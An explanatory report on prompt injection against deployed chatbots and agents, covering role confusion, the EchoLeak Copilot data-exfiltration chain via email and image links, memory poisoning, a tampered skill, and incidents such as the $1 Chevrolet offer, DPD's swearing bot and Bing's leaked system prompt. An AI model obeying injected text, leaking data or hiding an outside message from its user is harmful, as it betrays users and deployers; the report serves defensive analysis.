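# Prompt-injection attacks on deployed chatbots: how incidents occur and which policy gaps enable them

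## What is prompt injection, and why are chatbots open to it?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. A chatbot combines a language model with software that passes messages between the model and the user. In many products, this software also lets the model search the web, open documents, read email or look up an order. The organisation that offers the chatbot to the public, such as a shop, bank or government department, is the deployer, and it is often not the company that supplies the model.

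The unauthorised text can reach the chatbot in two ways. In direct injection, the person using the chatbot types it into the chat. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the chatbot reads while working for someone else, who may never see it. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that summarises customer reviews, and a customer asks what buyers think of a red kettle. One review tells whoever summarises it to recommend the blue kettle instead. A human clerk would pass this on as one reviewer's odd opinion. The assistant may do the same, or it may recommend the blue kettle. In either case, the reviewer only had to submit a review, not break into the shop's computers.

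### How a chatbot's context comes together

A model works only from its context, which is all the text it receives at once: system prompt, messages, retrieved content, tool results and stored memory. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, describes how these parts fit together. The application keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role. The deployer's standing instructions come first, such as to answer questions about its products and keep a friendly tone. These are usually called the system prompt, although OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and labels a deployer's instructions "developer". The customer's question follows, under the role "user".

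If the answer depends on something outside the conversation, the model makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as fetch the reviews. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the list as a new message with the role "tool", and runs the model again on the longer list. This repeats until the model writes a message that hands control back to the user. Some products also insert passages from a document collection or saved notes from earlier sessions. Software then converts the whole list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as one sequence.

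When the shop's assistant writes its answer, its context is a single sequence containing the shop's instructions, the customer's question, the assistant's request for the reviews, and the forty reviews. The reviews are untrusted content, meaning text from people with no authority to instruct the model, and they probably make up most of the sequence.

OpenAI ranks these sources by authority, with its own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Under this scheme, the sentence about the blue kettle is only information. But the scheme describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and trains for, and the company concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it. Text can also be given the wrong role before the model runs. OpenAI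 describes the user role as, among other things, a catch-all for data supplied by an application, so a deployer who pastes reviews there without marking them as quotations gives them the customer's authority.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much role labels affect a model's internal record of who is speaking. The researchers wrapped the same ordinary web passages in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effect on that activity. The researchers then ran it on a conversation about gardening with every label removed. This should have reduced it to guessing, but its average score for one of the roles fell only from 85 per cent to 83. The model's internal record of who was speaking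 evidently came from the way the text read, and it followed the wording rather than the label when the two conflicted.

They call this role confusion. The gardening test is a case study of one small model, but a larger result is consistent with it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a chatbot that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) send data out, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

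The model therefore has labels but nothing that enforces them. Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software weaknesses, argued at a conference in June 2026 that no mechanism reliably keeps the privileges of system prompt, user query and retrieved content apart (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). It is less clear whether this must remain so. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call the problem unsolvable, but they have better support for their admission in the next paragraph that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

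### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

The first known report of prompt injection came from Preamble, an AI security company, which wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and the matter stayed private until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. Before Preamble went public, Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which a passage submitted to GPT-3 for translation led the model to do something else. These were demonstrations that the attack works, with no known victim.

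The next day, 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison gave the problem the name that stuck. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that people were already building software on GPT-3 by gluing a user's text onto the end of their own instructions, and that Goodside's trick was therefore a security exploit. (A Twitter user had put the words "prompt injection" together in May, in a question about the same parallel with databases.)

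The attacks described so far were direct injections, in which a user works against the deployer. By early 2023 chatbots had begun to search the web and read the page open in a user's browser, so someone other than the user could also supply instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which an outsider with no access to the system works against the user, the deployer or both. They planted instructions in material that a chatbot was likely to retrieve. These were again demonstrations, carried out on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications the researchers had built themselves.

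The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a weakness in websites that security staff have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a programmer carelessly builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of commands, a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's input separately, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command.

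Willison hoped that model suppliers would offer the same thing, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader soon told him that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, and that injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had concluded that the fix was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the fullest argument for why separating instructions from data fails in a language model. A database executes commands but only stores or compares data, so a defence can enforce the separation. A language model performs a single operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, so instructions and data entered separately still become part of the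 same sequence. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking data as data and screening for suspicious text can each lower the odds of a successful attack, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

David C worries that people trained on SQL injection will look for an equivalent fix for prompt injection, install it and consider the problem solved. He suggests they think instead of a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", and an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk may be using it for the wrong job. He also sees a warning in the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few of them had defences, and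 it took a decade of breaches for habits to improve.

His argument is strongest on the remedy. The comparison with SQL injection still explains the cause well enough, since in both cases somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text into one string. His forecast that there will probably be no complete remedy is a judgement about present models.

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu instead liken the attacks to social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people, and report that the most effective real attacks now resemble it more than they resemble a bare command. They compare an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Such a worker often hears false stories, so a sensible employer caps the refunds. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a worker can tell a manager's memo from a customer's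 letter, and Ye and colleagues found that language models make this kind of distinction badly. Still, the NCSC and OpenAI give much the same advice, which is to assume that the system will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can then do.

### Why the same sentence can be a request or an attack

Context, not wording, determines whether the blue-kettle sentence is an injection. If the shop puts it in the system prompt because it has too many blue kettles, it is a legitimate instruction from the deployer. If it appears in a review and the customer asks for a summary, it is content for the assistant to report. If the customer says "read the top review and do what it suggests", the customer has given the reviewer some authority, within the limits set by the shop. The sentence becomes an injection when the customer wanted a summary and the assistant obeyed the review.

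Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, built a classification of attacks around this observation. They classify an injection by the planted text, the task the user authorised and the system the text enters, including its available tools, its memory and the sources its policy designates as trusted. Earlier schemes used only the planted text. For example, a sentence in a document saying to send a report to a certain address is content if the user asked for a summary, but a command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

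The system's policy assigns trust labels to sources. A company may decide that its assistant should trust email from colleagues and distrust email from outside. A request for confidential figures would then be ordinary business from a colleague but a likely attack from an outsider. These labels help, but Chang and colleagues note that an employee can turn hostile, that a label can be wrong, and that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction in it. A deployer also cannot simply block untrusted sources, such as reviews, because they may be what the customer asked about.

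A filter that inspects only the sentence therefore lacks the facts needed to classify it. The definition also does not require malice. A reviewer who wrote the sentence as a joke, with no thought of chatbots, could cause the same wrong recommendation as a rival manufacturer. Greshake and colleagues observed early on that retrieved text can trigger unwanted behaviour by accident, and OWASP's definition covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers.

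### Jailbreaks, invented answers and ordinary bugs

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its supplier trained into it, for example by persuading a shop's chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Persuading the chatbot to give a discount the shop never approved is a direct injection. The methods can look alike, and one message can do both.

Writers disagree on the boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking is an attempt to get past safety filters in the model itself. The US standards agency NIST treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection, which Willison,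 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only if the text impersonates a source of higher authority. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, separates the two because it says jailbreaking seeks access to a model's internal workings. That fits poorly with its description of jailbreaking, a few paragraphs earlier, as an attempt to bypass ethical constraints.

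OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the term most narrowly, for instructions from a third party only, so nothing a user types would qualify. The choice of definition affects any count of attacks. A survey that uses NIST's definition will include thousands of people trying to make a chatbot swear, all of whom OpenAI's definition excludes.

Invented answers are a separate failure. If an assistant says a kettle has a five-year guarantee and no document says so, the model has produced a plausible falsehood without being instructed to. Greshake and colleagues listed early embarrassments of search chatbots, including factual mistakes and hostile replies, and noted that no adversary was involved. OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes a similar distinction. It classifies being misled by a third party as pursuing the wrong goal, wrong facts as errors of execution, and dangerous requests from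 the user as harmful instructions. These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a customer who receives a wrong recommendation cannot know whether a review caused it.

Ordinary software bugs can occur without a language model. If the shop's website shows one customer another's order because a programmer forgot to check who was logged in, a few lines of code will fix it permanently. An injected instruction may do harm only because a bug like this elsewhere in the system gives the chatbot access it shouldn't have.

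### Controls, gaps and incidents

If nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, the deployer has to set limits outside it. A policy control is a rule about what a chatbot may read, do or disclose, together with whatever enforces that rule. Suppose the shop decides that its assistant may refund no more than £50. The shop has a control if its payment software rejects any larger sum. A limit written only in the system prompt doesn't qualify, because it is just more tokens in the context, and a customer's persuasive message could override it.

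A policy gap is a control that was missing, that had lapsed, or that the deployer enforced only by asking the model to comply. A refund limit lapses, for example, when a software update removes it and nobody notices. A written instruction alone counts as a gap because a refund limit matters when someone is trying to get around it, and that is when the instruction is weakest, even though it works most of the time with most customers.

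Much of the design of controls involves applying least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises reviews needs to read reviews, but it does not need customers' addresses or an outbound channel, which is any route by which data can leave the system, such as a link, an image request or an email. An injected instruction could use that access to cause real harm, whereas without it a hostile review can at worst produce a bad summary.

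Reports of prompt injection often conflate vulnerabilities, demonstrations, attempts and incidents, which carry very different weight as evidence. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, such as the one described in Preamble's letter to OpenAI. A demonstration shows that the weakness is real. An attempt is an attack on a live system with no known effect, such as a planted instruction that no chatbot obeyed. An incident is an attack that harmed someone.

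One of the earliest incidents came on 15 September 2022, within days of Willison's post. Remoteli.io, a recruitment company, had a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that replied automatically to posts about remote work. The bot took strangers' posts into its context and could publish under the company's name. *Incident 352* in the AI Incident Database records that users got it to repeat or generate whatever phrases they liked. This was real misuse, though the damage was mostly embarrassment. There was no check on the model's output before it appeared on the company's public account.

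In August 2026, OWASP's practitioners ranked prompt injection as the leading security risk of language-model applications for the third year running. Recorded incidents were nonetheless relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Both can be true because a risk ranking reflects vulnerabilities, which are widespread, while an incident count depends on whether attackers exploit them and whether anyone notices.

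Attack success rates need similar care. An attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's aim in a given test, and it depends a good deal on the test. Shadwell and Spânu mention a demonstration of an email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, that worked half the time. That figure applies to one email and one broad user request, which told the assistant to research the day's messages and check every source.

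## How does an injected instruction become a security incident?

An injected instruction causes harm only after several steps happen in order. Someone places the text in a source that a chatbot reads, such as an inbox, where it can sit for months and do nothing. The chatbot then retrieves the text, and the model treats it as an instruction. The chatbot carries out the instruction with whatever access the user or deployer has given it. It might send data out of the system, for example, or store a change that alters later conversations. A deployer can put a control at any of these steps.

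EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the stages connect. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's confidential data through Copilot by emailing one employee. They published their work in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711). The attack was a demonstration, with no known victim. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim's account and recorded which defence failed at each step.

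Security analysts call this kind of sequence a kill chain, because a defender who breaks one link stops the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses "promptware" to mean injections that behave like malicious software, and divides such attacks into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. The paper notes that attackers may skip or merge stages. EchoLeak, for example, did not need to persist in Copilot or spread to other systems. Following the injected text is a simpler way to decide where to put a control.

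### Getting into the context

Any source that accepts content from outsiders can be the entry point, including a review page, a public website or an inbox. EchoLeak's attacker needed only an employee's email address. They had no account at the target company and could not query Copilot, which answers only the organisation's logged-in users.

Controls at this stage limit who may contribute to a source and screen what arrives. Ordinary mail security scans for spam and malware, and Reddy and Gujral assume that a message containing only text would get past it. Microsoft had also installed a classifier, a program trained to recognise injection attempts, but it let through an email that read like normal business correspondence. David C distrusts filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence indefinitely. A trained classifier should cope with rewording better than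 a list of phrases, but it still only estimates whether a message is an attack.

The attack then depended on Copilot retrieving the email. When an employee asks a question, Copilot's software searches that person's emails and files for relevant passages and adds them to the context. The hostile email could therefore arrive alongside internal documents. Aim described the attack as "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Accounts differ on what triggered the retrieval, but neither involves carelessness by the employee. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the employee still had to use Copilot in the normal way. In Goldman's Fortune article, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss describes Copilot as scanning email in the background.

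Controls at the retrieval stage restrict which sources may share a context. Reddy and Gujral argue that email from outside should never have been in the same prompt as internal documents and the employee's question. They say that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. If those messages are excluded, however, Copilot may miss something the employee needs, such as a supplier's quotation.

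Once the email was in the context, Microsoft depended on the model to treat it as information rather than instructions. Microsoft (2025) lists two preventive techniques that a supplier can use to make this more likely: a more robust system prompt and Spotlighting, which separates untrusted input from the rest of the prompt. A deployer who relies on these alone still has a policy gap. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that can contain it.

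### Borrowing someone else's access

Copilot could read every email and file that the employee could read, but the attacker could read none of them. Aim's researchers called the exposure a "scope violation" because the model revealed data that it was not supposed to handle for outsiders.

Copilot was acting as a confused deputy, the term David C applies to language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in the directory where it was installed so that it could save statistics on its own use, but that directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file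 as the destination for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Much as the compiler did, Copilot mixed two parties' authority, using an employee's permission to read company files while acting on text from someone who had none. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly observes that harm from AI agents in general comes from combining actions that are each authorised. Reading an email, searching files and writing an answer were all part of Copilot's job.

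Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", which both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer could then give the compiler only files they were already entitled to change. This works for a compiler because a programmer knows which part of the code writes the debugging notes and which part writes the statistics. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's answer came from the email and which came from the employee's question.

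David C recommends a cruder rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A Copilot that had just read an outsider's email could then do only what the outsider could do, which is nothing inside the company. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have stopped Copilot from drafting a reply to a customer with figures from the company's own spreadsheet, which is the kind of work people buy it for.

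Least privilege limits what an attack can expose, since an assistant without access to the payroll files cannot leak them. The credential in EchoLeak was valid, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams have to verify whom the agent is acting for.

### Getting the data out

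Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack used its reply to get data out. The injected text led Copilot to put confidential details in a web address in that reply, and any request for the address would send the details to the attacker's server.

Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers to prevent this, but it missed one form of link. The researchers made the leak automatic by using an image, which a program displaying an answer will usually fetch without anyone clicking. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers used that service to send the data out.

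Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and there is so much to defend. That is a fair account of the classifier and the model, but not of the link filter or the list of approved sites. Those were ordinary software, and Microsoft could permanently correct the particular oversights in them. David C advises relying more on safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do. EchoLeak supports this advice, though someone still has to find every route by which data can leave before an attacker does.

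The email also led Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so that the employee would not learn that an outside message had influenced it. Logs are the main control against such concealment. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output where appropriate, along with its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Logging cannot stop the first successful leak, but it may reveal earlier attempts and let investigators reconstruct what happened.

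An attacker might want something other than data. Microsoft's list of possible consequences includes actions a chatbot takes with the user's credentials, such as sending a message or changing a record. The relevant controls are fixed limits in the software that carries out the action, like the shop's £50 ceiling on refunds, or a requirement that a person approve the action first. If the attacker wants a lasting change, the control has to limit what the chatbot may write to its memory.

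### Microsoft's fix, and whether customers were affected

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft soon after finding it. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further security issues around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral say the fix was completed in May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Gruss called five months very long for this kind of fix and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

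A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue so that the company could deal with it "before our customers were impacted". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also records that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. GCVE's public catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". No source contradicts this. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft is best placed to look for earlier attacks, and no outside examination of its records is public. The evidence that there were no known victims is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that there were no victims at all.

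In the same entry, Microsoft rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without privileges or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread from the flawed component to others and that an attacker might also alter some data.

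Fixing one attack route does not remove the general weakness. The Next Web puts SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw that required a single click, in the same class as EchoLeak.

### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

The day Aim published, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) called the attack an extended variant of one that had already appeared in a dozen products. Five days later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explained that those products all combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data through a system that has all three. The outbound channel is the easiest to overlook.

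Copilot met all three conditions, but Aim's researchers spent about three months studying it. Willison therefore overstates the risk to defended products when he says that an attacker can "easily" trick a system that meets the conditions. Checking for them is still useful because a deployer can do it without predicting what an attacker will write. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, and suppliers have usually chosen to close the outbound channel. Willison warns that nobody does this for people who connect their own tools. One tool may read private files while another reads public web pages, and neither supplier is responsible for the combination.

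The three conditions concern theft only. An injected instruction that makes an assistant delete a calendar or issue a refund needs no private data and sends nothing to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, widened the test to cover such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

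- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, booking or account. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant. A spam message instructs the assistant to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The developer can restrict the assistant to email from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches the context. The developer can also keep it away from real private data, so there is nothing sensitive to steal, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction removes one property and stops the attack at a different stage.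 An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could start by reading the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Injected text may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send data out.

EchoLeak shows why the rule can be hard to apply. In early 2025, a deployer might well have counted only two of the properties in Copilot. It read outside email and company files, but it could not send email, and Microsoft's software stripped outside links from its answers. That count would have been wrong, because an outbound channel that Microsoft believed it had closed was still open. The rule depends on what a system can actually do, and deployers often have only the supplier's description to go by.

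Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for covering changes of state but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". One of those pairs, untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state, can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could change only things of little consequence. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

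The reply successfully defends the rule, but the deployer still has the difficult task of deciding which systems count as sensitive. The Remoteli.io bot, for instance, embarrassed the recruitment company it posted for without needing any private data. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the bot complied with the rule only if the company's public account did not count as sensitive, a question the company probably didn't settle until after the incident.

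Neither test covers false answers. The shop's assistant can recommend the blue kettle with no access to private data, no outbound channel and no power to change anything. Meta acknowledges the omission and classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but how serious it is depends on who relies on the answer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements, and a candidate whose CV contains an instruction to approve it. The wrong verdict alone is enough for a better candidate to lose the interview. Controls for false answers have to act on the answer itself or on how much people rely on it.

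Meta concedes that human approval can fail when users confirm a warning without reading it, and that there is no convenient time to ask for approval during some background tasks.

### Which attacks a control can catch

Most controls check for one kind of change and miss others. To help match controls to attacks, Chang and colleagues at Microsoft, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich classify attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories. Four dimensions are most relevant to policy: the trust label of the source, whether the attack seeks a lasting change to the agent, whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content, and whether the user's task still completes. The categories describe what the attacker intended, whether or not the attack succeeded.

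Many defences limit what untrusted content can influence, so whether they apply depends on how the system labels the source. They would have covered EchoLeak's email, but they offer little protection when the instruction arrives through a source that the system's policy trusts. In one demonstration, a user chose to install a "skill", a file of instructions that extends an agent. The file was an altered copy of a legitimate skill, and it directed Anthropic's assistant Claude to run a command of the attacker's choosing.

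An attack can also target the agent's memory, preferences or configuration. Chang and colleagues contrast an instruction to send one invoice to an attacker with an instruction to save a rule that every invoice should go there. Deleting the first invoice does not delete the rule. The agent may later treat the rule as trusted guidance even though an outsider wrote it, and controls on untrusted sources would then no longer apply. A deployer therefore needs separate controls on what enters memory and how the agent reuses it. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using a document about Albert Einstein with an injected instruction that later affected other conversations. Companies have tried something similar outside research. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that were meant to make assistants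 remember those companies favourably. Microsoft counted prompts, not altered recommendations. Most test suites for defences concentrate on attacks that seek no lasting change.

Restricting an assistant's tools can block actions added by an injected instruction, but it does not stop the instruction from changing the content of a permitted action. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an unpaid invoice for $500. If an injected instruction makes the assistant pay the invoice, a control that permits only reading will block the payment. If the instruction makes the assistant report a total of $50, the same control will not catch the error, because the assistant still performs only the action the employee requested. If the employee had authorised a payment, checking the name of the tool would not be enough either, because the money could go to the wrong account.

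An attack is less likely to be noticed if the assistant still completes the user's task. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a report to a supervisor. If the attacker's instruction diverts the report, the supervisor will eventually ask where it is. But if the assistant sends it to both the supervisor and the attacker, the supervisor has no reason to ask. Checking that the task succeeded won't reveal the attack, so a reviewer has to check what else the assistant did.

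By these labels, EchoLeak came from an untrusted source and was not meant to cause lasting change. It arguably altered only the content of Copilot's answer, and left the employee's task intact. Chang and colleagues note that such an attack gets past checks on both actions and task completion. The employee would have received an answer to the question, perhaps with what looked like a broken image in it.

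## What has gone wrong when users manipulated public chatbots directly?

The chatbot on a company's public website accepts messages from anyone who opens the page, so people can try to manipulate it directly, whereas EchoLeak's attacker could reach Copilot only through someone else's inbox. Bored customers and professional testers have both manipulated public chatbots this way, with results ranging from getting a rude poem to viewing another customer's account.

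### Embarrassing replies and unauthorised promises

One weekend in December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the Chevrolet of Watsonville dealership's website. Its chat window was labeled as powered by ChatGPT. To see how general the bot was, White asked it to write a computer program, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White's screenshots spread within hours, and other people began trying to get the bot to act against the dealership's interests. One got it to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

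White's request was hardly an attack, since he asked an off-topic question and got an answer. The $1 offer was a direct injection and real misuse, although the user meant it as a joke. Shoppers normally asked the bot about things like brake lights or service appointments, and there are no reports that it could complete a sale. Business Insider noted that the offer was not legally binding, and nobody seems to have bought a car for $1. A later section covers when a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements.

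The bot came from Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, several hundred of which used its chatbots. An automatic alert about unusual traffic reached its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, and his team shut the bot down on that dealer's site. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said it had counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the bot over the weekend. It said the bot had thwarted every one and had never shared dealership data, and that a new update would identify and ban pranksters.

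"Every one" is too strong, unless Fullpath meant only attempts to get at data. Horwitz made a more modest claim to Business Insider, that failed attempts far outnumbered the handful of screenshots that went viral. This is better supported, because Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. The screenshots are also imperfect evidence, because The Autopian's reporters could not reproduce the silly answers when they tried the bot about a day after the first reports. Fullpath had largely locked it down by then. If only a few of the 3,000 attempts worked, the attack success rate was very low, but the dealership was still mocked nationwide. Something kept the bot on the subject of cars, but no check caught a price of $1 before the reply appeared.

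DPD, a parcel delivery firm, had a similar experience a month later. Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel through the firm's support chatbot. IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* reports his complaint that it could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. He then explored what it could do, and it told him a joke, wrote a poem about its own uselessness, swore at him and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Beauchamp posted the results on X on 18 January 2024. One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

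This was also real, if mild, misuse, because a customer got the bot to act against its deployer. DPD lost some reputation, and Beauchamp was no closer to finding his parcel. DPD said that it had used an AI element in its chat successfully for several years, that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI element. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) observed in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot seemed to be back online by Monday 22 January.

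If DPD's explanation is right, the case is an example of a lapsed control. But DPD did not say what the update changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed a filter, replaced the model or did something else. The explanation may also be incomplete. The bot told Beauchamp that it was not allowed to swear, then swore when he pressed it. Models can invent rules, but DPD probably had a rule against swearing and relied on the model to follow it. An ordinary word filter on the bot's replies would have caught the swearing, even after a bad update, but not the poem.

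### Bing Chat and the secrecy of system prompts

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The next day, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, used a direct injection to make it display its system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), the prompt contained the bot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. It also contained rules about tone, copyrighted books and lyrics, and jokes that could hurt a group of people.

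A chatbot can make up a system prompt, but on Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, which made it unlikely that the chatbot had invented it. By Friday, Liu's original message had stopped working. He suspected that Microsoft had only adjusted a content filter, tried another approach and got the prompt again. On 14 February, Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine and called it part of "an evolving list of controls".

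Both students gave demonstrations on a live product. Bing Chat could search the web and read its own instructions, but the students obtained only the instructions, which contained no personal data. Microsoft's word "controls" overstates the protection. The rule about the codename was a sentence in the same text that the bot displayed, nothing else enforced it, and it failed the day after the launch.

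If the prompt had contained a password, the same demonstration would have been a serious breach. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, deployers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose system prompt limits a customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. Learning the limit helps an attacker a little, but the main fault is that the bank relied on the model to enforce it. Passwords and other credentials belong in systems that the model cannot read directly. OWASP adds that keeping the prompt's exact wording private achieves little, because a patient user can work out most of the rules by watching what the bot refuses.

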